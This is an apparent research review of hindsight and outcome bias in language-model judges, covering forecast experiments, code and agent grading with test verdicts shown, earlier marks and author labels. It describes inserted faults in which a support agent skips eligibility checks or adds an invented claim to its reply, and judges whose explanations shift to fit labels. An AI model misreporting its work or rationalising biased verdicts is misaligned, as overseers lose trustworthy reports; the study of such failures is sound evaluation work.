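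Reasoning effort may have had a similar effect. Without the ignore instruction, the shift in Gemini 3.8 Flash was +9.0 at low effort and −3.1 at high effort. Jhang did not preregister a comparison between the two settings and collected part of the high-effort data later than planned, so the difference needs a separate test. If it is confirmed, longer reasoning could produce much of the instruction's effect, which is another reason to compare alternative-generation prompts with other prompts of equal length.

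Individual answers can shift a lot even when the average shift is near zero. The average for gpt-oss-120b was 0.03 points, but the width of its interval implies a standard deviation of about 13 points across items. Some of that is ordinary variation. When Jhang repeated 96 of the single-estimate questions word for word, gpt-oss-120b gave the same number only 36 times, compared with 70 times for GPT-6.1 Sol. The rest could be upward shifts on some items and downward shifts on others, which cancel in the average. Jhang reports signed shifts and not the distance from the blind score, so we can't tell how close a typical reconstruction came to its forecast.

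### Why a model might shift the wrong way

The most natural explanation is overcorrection. A model that has to disregard an outcome may lower its answer too far when compensating for the outcome's expected influence. A judge that overcorrects would be too lenient with a reviewer who should have foreseen a failure, and would make a sound decision that succeeded seem riskier than it was.

Sonnet's results fit this account well, since its shift was slightly positive without the ignore instruction and negative with it. High-effort Flash's results fit poorly, since its shift was already −3.1 without the instruction. The instruction can account for less than a point of that model's total shift. If the model was overcorrecting, the retrospective question alone must have been enough to cause it.

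The wording of the questions could also produce a negative shift. The forecast question asks for the probability of an outcome, while the reconstruction question asks for a prediction from the situation alone. A model might interpret the second as a request to assume as little as possible, and so give lower numbers. Testing this would require putting the reconstruction question to a model that has not learned the outcome. In Jhang's design, the forecast question is the only one that models answered without knowing the outcome, so the negative shifts could come from the disclosed outcome, the change of question or both.

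COPA's test items are also public, so a model may have seen them in training and remember the intended answers, even though the situations are invented and have no real outcome to remember, as a share price would. Its forecast for the intended answer could then be close to 100%, leaving disclosure little room to raise it and much more room to lower it. Newly written items would remove this possibility. Jhang lists public exposure, wording and noise in the forecasts as possible influences but does not identify any of them as the cause.

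### Five estimates of one outcome

Jhang was mainly interested in a different remedy. In half of the calls, the prompt asked for five probability estimates and a weight for how likely the model thought each one was. Jhang used the weighted average as the answer. Averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, and having to give five numbers might make a model rely less on its first one.

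Jhang gives an example from another experiment in the same study. Tomasz is 34, spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The model has to estimate how likely it is that he is a long-distance truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club near his home. When the prompt asked for one estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When it asked for five, the model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%.

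All five numbers are about the same statement, and the model did not have to describe another job Tomasz might have or give a reason why the statement could be true. Likewise, a model in the hindsight experiment could give five probabilities for a bicycle theft without considering that a shopkeeper might have kept an eye on the bicycle. A model asked for several estimates only has to express how unsure it is about one probability, so Jhang's results do not test the effect of imagining other outcomes, though the two techniques are easy to confuse.

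The table compares the two formats with the ignore instruction included. Each shift is calculated from a forecast and a reconstruction in the same format. Before rounding, two of the single-estimate figures differ slightly from those given above because one item lacked a usable five-estimate answer.

| Model | Shift with one estimate | Shift with five estimates (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
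| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −2.7 (−4.0 to −1.5) | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −2.0 | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.1) | +4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +6.2 (3.6 to 8.8) | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −2.0 (−5.3 to 1.2) | +5.7 |

In high-effort Flash, the 4.5-point change moved the average from clearly below zero to slightly above it. The new average's interval includes zero, so there is no good evidence that the format pushed the model past its forecast into the hindsight bias typical of people. In gpt-oss-120b, the average reconstruction matched the average forecast when the model gave one estimate, but asking for five shifted it 6 points into that bias.

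The format therefore raised the shift in five of the six configurations, which helped models whose shift had been too low but harmed the one whose shift had been about right. Testing only high-effort Flash would suggest that asking for several estimates removes the bias, while testing only gpt-oss-120b would suggest that it causes the bias. Jhang had preregistered the comparison for the four commercial configurations. The changes in Sonnet and high-effort Flash held up, but the change in low-effort Flash did not hold up in a check that filled in the missing answer with the least favourable possible value.

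Asking for five estimates instead of one also made some models assign a lower probability to an outcome the prompt had already disclosed. When the prompt disclosed the outcome and repeated the forecast question, gpt-oss-120b's average fell from 93% with one estimate to 82% with five, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 94% to 75%. Asking for five numbers encourages a model to spread them out, and near 100% they can only spread downward. Sonnet's average rose from 75% to 79%.

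A follow-up experiment suggests that what the prompt asks for affects error more than how the estimates are averaged. Jhang gave probability problems with exact answers to four models: Qwen3-8B and three that were not in the main experiment. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points with one estimate, 7.8 with several unweighted estimates and 10.5 with several weighted ones. Giving the estimates in the weighted responses equal weight changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights must have changed the estimates themselves. Asking the models just to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points. The problems disclosed no outcomes, so the experiment did not directly test hindsight bias.

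Another follow-up came closer to testing alternative outcomes. The same four models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the probabilities to add up to 100%, and 7.4 when Jhang removed that requirement and rescaled them afterwards. Asking about each option in a separate call gave an error of 7.0, which was not a detectable improvement on 7.4. Here too, the prompt supplied the options and no result was known. An experiment on generating alternatives would have to disclose a result and have the model think of the other possibilities itself.

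### Hindsight in medical records

The results for medical cases differ from those for the everyday puzzles. In *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026), Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues studied how exposure to future data affects a model's judgment. According to Jhang, they found that models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias.

Such a shift may be legitimate, just as a program is less likely to be good if it fails a test. If doctors find a serious infection on the second day, a model should use that finding when asked what was wrong on the first day, but not when asked what a doctor could have concluded on the first day. The two questions are easy to confuse in a prompt, much as GPT-6.1 Sol may have confused the probability of an outcome with the fact that it had occurred.

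Medical records can also contain hindsight before a model judge reads them. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examined tests in which models diagnose patients from case summaries. A language model often writes these summaries from hospital notes that date from after the diagnosis. For 1,053 emergency admissions, the researchers wrote a second version of each case from the patient's arrival record and sections of the notes about earlier health. Four open models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right in 25.4% of cases with the arrival version and 39.7% with the usual summary.

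Removing the names of diagnoses from both versions changed the gap only slightly, from 14.2 points to 14.8. The summaries also contained less obvious clues, such as "melena" (black stools that often indicate bleeding in the gut). Some of those details may have been available when the patient arrived, but the arrival records did not include the history that a doctor takes at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

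The finding matters for any experiment that needs a blind score. If somebody who knew the result selected the facts, the result can influence a model even when the text never states it. The experiment will then underestimate the bias, as it does when a model remembers the result from training. Jhang's experiment described the situation with the same text in every condition, but a study of real incident reports or patient files would need material recorded before anyone knew the result.

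## Judging code and coding agents when the test result is shown

Software can test a program in seconds, so a code evaluation system often has the result before a judge reads the work. Along with the test result, the judge may see a reference solution (a known correct answer to the task), which Yan and colleagues also describe as shown by default. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier method, ICE-Score, in which a model scored code with or without a reference solution in its prompt. The scores correlated only weakly to moderately with test outcomes, and the strength of the correlation depended partly on whether the prompt included the reference.

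When the test result is already known, a judge is useful for what it can add to that result. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents' attempts with known good ways of solving the same tasks. Some attempts, called "Lucky Passes", passed the tests despite a poor process. Among the attempts that failed, 54.9% had stayed fairly close to a good process. A judge that scores attempts by whether they passed can't identify either group.

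### Four versions of the same record

The regression-test study shows in the most detail how showing the test result affects a judge's scores. Three small Qwen3 models made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks from seven Python projects. Each agent could take up to 14 actions, such as reading files, searching the code and running a draft test on the buggy program. The researchers then ran each submitted test once on the buggy program to get the verdict. The test ran and failed, as it should, in 722 attempts. It ran without failing in 186 and did not run at all in 232. In the other 115, the agent submitted nothing.

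A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, so the researchers added a check that neither agents nor judges saw. The test had to pass once the real repair was in place, pass again on a second run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 attempts met all three conditions.

The judge rated each record from 1 to 5 for grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

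The main judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It scored every attempt under four conditions.

| What the judge received | AUC | Change from the record alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 0.728 | |
| The record and the real repair | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The record and the verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| The record without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

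Only the verdict made a clear difference. It also raised the AUC of a 14-billion-parameter judge by 0.071 even though that judge reasoned before scoring, so reasoning did not stop the verdict from affecting the score.

Yan and colleagues had expected the real repair to matter more, because a judge that has it can work out whether the test would detect the bug. Perhaps this judge wasn't capable enough to do that, and a stronger model might then gain more from the repair. Removing the tool outputs made no clear difference either, but this did not fully hide the result, because the agent's own comments stayed in the record and could mention that its test had failed.

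### What the higher AUC proves

The verdict is a good predictor of the hidden check, even for someone who never reads the record. All 208 successful tests had run and failed on the buggy program, as had those from 514 of the 1,047 unsuccessful attempts. Suppose a judge gives one mark to every test that ran and failed, and a lower mark to everything else. A success then beats 533 of the unsuccessful attempts and ties with 514, so the AUC is

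(533 + ½ × 514) / 1,047 ≈ 0.75.

This is higher than the 0.728 that Qwen3-32B achieved when it read the record without the verdict. A judge can therefore improve its AUC just by adding points when the verdict is good.

The main judge may have done little more than that. When Yan and colleagues combined its blind score with the verdict in a simple statistical model, the AUC was 0.820, close to the informed judge's 0.831. They found no clear improvement when they added the informed score to a model that already had the blind score and the verdict. The informed score looks like a mixture of the verdict and the score the judge would have given anyway, and there is no good evidence that knowing the verdict helped the judge understand the record better.

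The gain in AUC therefore shows that the test result affected a score meant to rate the work, but it doesn't show that the score became wrong, because the result is also evidence about the work. AUC depends only on how a judge ranks the attempts, so it would rise whether the judge added a reasonable number of points for a good result or far too many.

The study also gave the judge only true verdicts, so it could not measure the effect of false ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) added hints to the prompts of small models that judged code, for example about which answer an authority preferred. Accuracy rose sharply when the hint pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one. If the experiment had used only correct hints, they would have looked helpful. None of the hints was a test result, so we don't know whether a false verdict would lower accuracy as much.

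### A comparison that would show bias

A test for bias needs work of equal quality with different verdicts. Yan and colleagues matched some attempts for another purpose. In 46 pairs, the same agent model had attempted the same task twice and received the same verdict, but only one attempt passed the hidden check. The blind score was higher for the successful attempt in 26 pairs, lower in 9 and equal in 11. This suggests that the blind score contains information the verdict lacks. The comparison can't show how the verdict affects the judge, because both attempts in each pair received the same verdict.

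The released data allow the opposite comparison, because they include all 1,255 records with the judges' scores, and each agent model made two or four attempts at every task. Anyone could look for attempts at the same task with equal blind scores but different verdicts and compare their informed scores. They could also measure how far each informed score is from the blind score. These figures would show how much the verdict changes the judge's scores, but not that it changes them too much, since two attempts with equal blind scores can still differ in quality, and the verdict is evidence of that difference.

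We would learn more by looking at the five ratings separately. According to Yan and colleagues, recovery is the only one with no link to how they defined the hidden check, and blind ratings of recovery barely predicted success (AUC 0.517). If the verdict raised recovery ratings as much as the others, that would be hard to justify. Psychologists call it a halo effect when one good impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities. *ClawTrack* (2026) tries to prevent the halo effect by telling the judge to score each quality independently. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed closely with human experts (a correlation of 0.91 across 200 pairs of scores). But the experts had the same instruction, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the instruction reduced the effect.

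The strongest test would require new runs of the judge, which are cheap because the model is open. Researchers could give the judge each record twice, once with the true verdict and once with a false one, so that only the verdict differed. Even then, the judge would have a reason to change its mark if it treated the false verdict as true. Researchers could remove that reason by using a result that has nothing to do with the test, such as a statement that the machine lost power before the test could run. If the judge still marked the work below its blind score by more than its scores normally vary, that would be outcome bias.

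### When the final reply hides the fault

Some judges of agents see only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so they have to infer the quality of the work from that reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used a simulated customer-support desk to test how much such judges miss. The agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund or passing the case to a human.

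A script produced correct runs, and Mohammadi copied them and inserted one fault into each copy. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of the types left the final reply unchanged. In one of these, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility.

The main judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024. Given only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types. It could not have detected any of these faults, because its input was the same as for the correct run, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. For instance, it flagged 13 of the 17 full-price refunds among the correct runs, and its apparent detection rate was higher for faults that occurred only in refund cases.

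Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the original correct runs from its flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference is 0 for a judge that flags both at the same rate and 1 for a judge that flags every faulty copy and no correct run. A second experiment varied both the information given to the judge and the instructions in the prompt.

| What the judge saw | What the prompt asked for | Difference in flag rate, faults that left the reply unchanged |
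|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

No instruction can make up for missing evidence, but the instruction matters when the judge has the evidence. In the first experiment, the judge that checked every step also flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

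The faults also allow a small test of outcome bias, though Mohammadi did not design them for it. An agent that skipped the eligibility check always refunded the full price. In 25 cases that was the right amount, so the omission did no harm. In another 25 the shop should have kept a restocking fee, so the customer got too much. The judge that checked each step flagged all 50, so it caught the missing check even when the refund was correct. These were yes-or-no verdicts, however, and a judge could flag both groups but still score the harmful cases lower. It would be useful to repeat the test with graded scores, because the same mistake ends well or badly depending on a fact that the agent never checked.

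Even when the judge checked the steps, it missed most of the false statements in the agent's replies. In one of the other two types of fault, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The judge caught 9 of these 50 faults, and 8 of the 9 involved the same sentence about a voucher.

Inserted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. When Mohammadi had a model run the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found problems in 13 of 60 runs. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of those 13 runs and 4 of the other 47. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47.

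### A reasonable decision followed by an outage

None of these experiments gave a judge the same decision with different stated results, as the surgery case does. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It used short dilemmas about software projects, in which a developer describes a situation and asks the model to choose between two answers. Each dilemma has a neutral version and one worded to trigger one of eight biases, including hindsight bias.

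In the hindsight pairs, the developer has already made the decision and describes what happened next. The outcome is unremarkable in the neutral version and a serious failure, such as a major outage, in the biased version, which doesn't confirm that the decision caused the failure. Both versions end by asking whether what the developer did was appropriate, regardless of the outcome. Because this question is about the quality of the decision rather than the likelihood of the failure, the pairs measure outcome bias, although the benchmark labels it hindsight bias. The words "regardless of the outcome" also act as a short instruction to ignore the outcome.

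The researchers wrote 16 pairs by hand and had language models write about 300 more for each bias. To check that the added wording did not change the right answer, they translated both versions into Prolog, a programming language for deriving conclusions from stated facts and rules. They kept a pair only if both programs reached the same answer in the same number of steps.

Six inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered both versions. On average, their answers differed in 35.3% of the hindsight pairs, the highest rate for any of the eight biases. The lowest rate was 5.9%, for anchoring (relying too heavily on the first figure or idea one meets), so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the hindsight result. The models' explanations were also less likely to acknowledge hindsight bias than any other bias. GPT-4.1 mini acknowledged it in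 only 12% of cases, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to tell whether the result influenced the judge.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable despite the Prolog check, because an outage soon after a release might suggest that the developer tested the code less carefully than the story implies. Stating that an unrelated fault caused the outage would rule out that inference. The pairs also compare a bad outcome with a neutral one, so they don't show whether models give too much credit for a lucky success.

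### Warnings, reasoning and best practices

In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) tested whether prompts can reduce these effects. They gave 2,368 pairs of dilemmas to the same six models, beginning with four prompts from earlier research. The first warned the model, "Make sure your reasoning is not influenced by any cognitive bias". The second told the model that it was an unbiased software engineer, the third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth asked the model to explain why its decision might be biased.

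They also tried a new approach that had the model describe the relevant software engineering best practices and then use them to justify its choice. For comparison, they ran a variant that supplied the best practices, taken from the Prolog rules behind each dilemma. The table shows how often the answer changed between the two versions of a dilemma, across all eight biases.

| Added to the prompt | Pairs with a changed answer |
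|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Warning | 10.3% |
| "Unbiased engineer" role | 10.2% |
| Warning and role | 8.3% |
| Model describes best practices first | 7.2% |
| Model describes best practices first, with warning | 6.3% |
| Researchers supply best practices | 7.6% |

Together, the warning and the role reduced bias slightly. The reduction was significant across all the biases combined, but not for hindsight or any other single bias. Step-by-step reasoning raised the overall bias rate by about 3 percentage points, so extra text before an answer can increase a judge's bias as well as reduce it.

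Describing best practices roughly halved the overall rate, but when models had to come up with the practices themselves, their answers to the hindsight pairs became more sensitive to the outcome. When the researchers supplied the practices, sensitivity to the outcome fell further than with any other prompt. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a model that has read about a failure uses best practices to explain it. For example, a model that knows about an outage might recall that careful teams release software in stages, and then fault a developer for not doing so, even though the developer's decision was reasonable.

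The supplied practices had a large advantage because they came from the same rules that determined the correct answer, and they may have nearly revealed it. The contrast still matters for prompts that ask for alternatives, because they also ask a model to write something after it has read the result. The result could influence which alternatives the model generates and how plausible it makes them sound.

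None of the prompts in the software study asked for other outcomes, so this remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers could have the model write its best practices, or its alternatives, from a copy of the dilemma that stops before the outage, and then add that text to the judge's prompt. Sovrano and colleagues recommend hiding the outcome or asking the model to restate the case counterfactually, but they tested neither. They also did not test frontier models, and they estimate that repeating all their experiments on one would cost $3,000 to $8,000.

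## Grading essays and other texts when an earlier mark or label is shown

Graders often see a mark from an earlier grader, an acceptance or rejection, a prize, or a label saying who wrote the text. These aren't outcomes in the sense that an operation has an outcome, but they can influence a judge in the same way.

Acceptances, rejections and prizes are the labels most like outcomes, because they come after the author has finished writing, are clearly good or bad, and depend partly on luck, such as who was on the panel. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers, and some were told that a similar conference had already rejected the paper. Of the separate criteria, those reviewers underrated quality the most. But a rejection also reflects the opinion of people who read the paper, so it is better evidence about the text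 than a patient's death from a known 8% risk is about the surgeon's decision.

An earlier mark can also cause anchoring, the tendency to be pulled toward a number already seen. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025) describes the classic demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

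Anchoring depends on the size of the earlier mark, while outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad. Suppose a grader would give an essay 60 without seeing an earlier mark, but learns that it previously got 65 and failed because the pass mark was 70. Anchoring would raise the new mark toward 65, and outcome bias would lower it below 60.

Bornmann and Ganser asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some saw the paper's true citation count, a kind of later result, and others saw a random access code. The citation count had almost no effect on the ratings, but the random code had a small, statistically significant one. The researchers already knew the papers, which may have protected them from the citation counts.

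An authorship label can lead to deference, where the grader trusts the source instead of the writing. The label is not an outcome, because nothing has happened to the text. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had language models review the same manuscripts under different author names and institutions. Papers attributed to low-prestige institutions got lower quality scores in every field.

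### A failing mark on an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier mark affects model judges. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts to be "competent but not exceptional", five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models, all from 2024 or 2025, marked each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

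In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In the second, it also read that the text was a revision. The third condition added the attempt number and the mark an earlier attempt had received. The researchers drew that mark at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a fail. They ran each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, which gave 185,271 usable marks.

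| Model | Shift in mark when the prompt included an earlier mark (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
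| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower marks, though for two of them the shift was tiny. The average shift was about −0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only −0.05 for code reviews.

The judges were not told that the earlier mark was random. If they treated it as genuine, they had some reason to lower their own, since a writer whose last attempt got 1.5 may well have produced another weak text, but it was a poor reason because they had the new text to judge and the revision may have fixed the faults. Exam boards face a similar ambiguity when two people mark the same script. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* notes that examiners agree more when the second knows the first one's mark. The second examiner may have made good use of that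 mark or been swayed by it.

We also can't be sure that the shift is anchoring. Every earlier mark was a fail, so a judge that penalized failed texts would produce the same drop. If the judge is anchoring, its mark should rise with the earlier one. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average mark was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when it read that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier mark. Whether that earlier mark was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, which looks more like a reaction to failure than like anchoring. On a summarization task, however, GPT-4.1's mark rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier mark. An experiment with high earlier marks would show whether they raise the new mark, and would let researchers calculate an outcome gap.

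### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summarization task, again with GPT-4.1. One prompt required the judge to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The other told the judge to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

| Prompt | Average blind score | Average informed score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
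| No remedy | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. The warning made the judge more generous whether or not an earlier mark was present. That alone brought the informed score to within 0.20 of the original blind score, compared with 0.43 without the warning, so the warning would look successful to anyone who had not also tested it on the blind version.

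With the warning, the size of the earlier mark no longer mattered, but the overall drop remained. Perhaps the judge stopped using the number but still reacted to being told that an earlier attempt had failed, though this is a guess based on one model and one text.

The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 checked whether messaging campaigns followed the rules. For 219 campaigns, the researchers showed the judge a wrong label as if it were an earlier decision. Without a remedy, the label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the label. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without the label, and to 62.6% with it. A warning that fails on one task may therefore work on another, so users would have to test it on their own tasks.

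Warnings often fail with people too. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, participants who had read an explanation of anchoring and a request to resist it still showed the effect on 14 of 18 questions.

### Naming the author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) studied labels that give a text's source but no mark or verdict. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of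 the four models by name.

When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2%. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5% drop was not statistically significant. But for statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more when they were attributed to a person from China.

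The explanations suggest that DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 changed their scores because they judged whether a statement suited its author instead of whether it was right. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when "a person" had written it and 0% when "a person from China" had. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American, on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system. This is neither anchoring nor deference. Some models in Jhang's hindsight experiment may similarly have answered a different question from the one intended.

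*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's news article about the study, recommends running the same question twice, once with the source and once without it, or checking the answer with a second model. Running it twice gives the user a blind score and shows how much the label changes the score. A second model is a weaker check if it sees the same label, since all four models marked down the Chinese author and a second model could have repeated the first one's error.

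### When the reasons change with the label

In the software dilemmas, knowing about a failure seemed to influence the best practices that models wrote down. Seeing a label may influence a judge's written reasons in the same way, which would weaken any remedy that relies on those reasons.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges' explanations shift to fit a label. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older, extractive program. In other conditions, they swapped the labels, replaced them with a meaningless badge, or showed the swapped labels first and corrected them afterwards.

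To isolate the labels' effect on explanations, the analysis used only cases where the judge gave the same verdict with swapped labels as with no labels. A text-similarity measure classed about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations as leaning toward the label, along with 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most about 10% of those from each of the other three models. So the label influenced some judges' explanations even when it had not changed their verdicts.

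Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations changed heavily in all five models, by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are doubtful because 0.5 already means no similarity by the study's formula. A higher score means that the two explanations point partly in opposite directions, which is unlikely when both defend the same verdict on the same texts. In a later test, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant words, judges that used the ordinary prompt scored only 0.14 to 0.18 on the same measure.

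The study compared three ways of asking for reasons. The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second had the judge reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third had the judge write notes with quotations from the texts, then score from those notes alone, without being able to change them.

| Format | Verdict changed after the labels were corrected | Explanations that echoed the padding |
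|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 76–85% | 30–55% |
| Reasoning by criteria, then verdict | 76–82% | 48–70% |
| Fixed notes with quotations, then scores | 5–22% | 15–26% |

Reasoning by criteria hardly helped against labels and made the judges more vulnerable to padding. Fixed notes helped a great deal, although the judges that used them also declared most of the equal pairs ties. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, but its result for reasoning by criteria agrees with the larger shift that Kapetanovic and colleagues found in GPT-4.1. So asking a judge to write before scoring is not enough. An alternative-generation prompt usually lets the model write anything while it can see the result, so it lacks the restriction that seems to have made the notes useful.

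Haverals and Martin (2025) give an example of such a change of reasons in *The human-authorship halo*. They used passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write rival versions in 30 of those styles. Judges chose the passage that better matched the style. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the author labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. Among 556 human judges, the share rose from 47.8% to 61.5%. The models' bias was about as large when the author was described as "an award-winning AI".

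One of the styles forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models still chose that version in 63.9% of runs when it was mislabeled as human-written, up from 28.9% with the correct label. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often with the wrong label (18.2%) than with the correct one (38.7%).

In a second experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations for choices between the same two texts, with only the labels changed. The models changed their choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and in 96% of those cases they moved at least one argument, such as an appeal to natural voice, from one text to the other. Some changes of choice were probably random, but for every type of argument, at least 85% of the moves were to the text labelled as human. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so, as with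 the software dilemmas, the explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choice.

### Graders who learn what happened later

No published experiment seems to have told essay graders, human or model, whether a student later won a university place or what final grade the student received. In the closest test, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors' reasoning in six invented cases. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and deteriorates from an undiagnosed clot in the other.

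The supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 6 is a pass. The gap did not change when they graded the trainee again after writing feedback. About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome, but they made 31% more negative comments after a bad outcome. The feedback would have given a trainee little sign that luck had affected the grade. The supervisors were not asked to imagine other outcomes, so this tests reflection in general rather than the effect of generating alternatives.

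A similar experiment on essays would need new essays of varying quality and a later result unrelated to that quality. For example, the grader could be told that the student had won or lost a university place in a lottery among equally qualified applicants. The grader would have no earlier mark to anchor on and no expert opinion to defer to, so a gap between the grades would be outcome bias. The blind and informed scores would also have to come from the same version of the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model essay graders, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, which could easily hide the effect of a result or be mistaken for it.

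## What happened when people were told to think of other outcomes

The supervisors who graded trainee doctors wrote feedback, but nobody asked them to imagine a different outcome. Psychologists have tested that technique on people since the 1970s, along with simpler ones such as warnings. Most of the experiments measured probability estimates and only a few measured ratings of a person's conduct, so they are better evidence on hindsight bias than on outcome bias.

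### Asking people to answer as if they did not know

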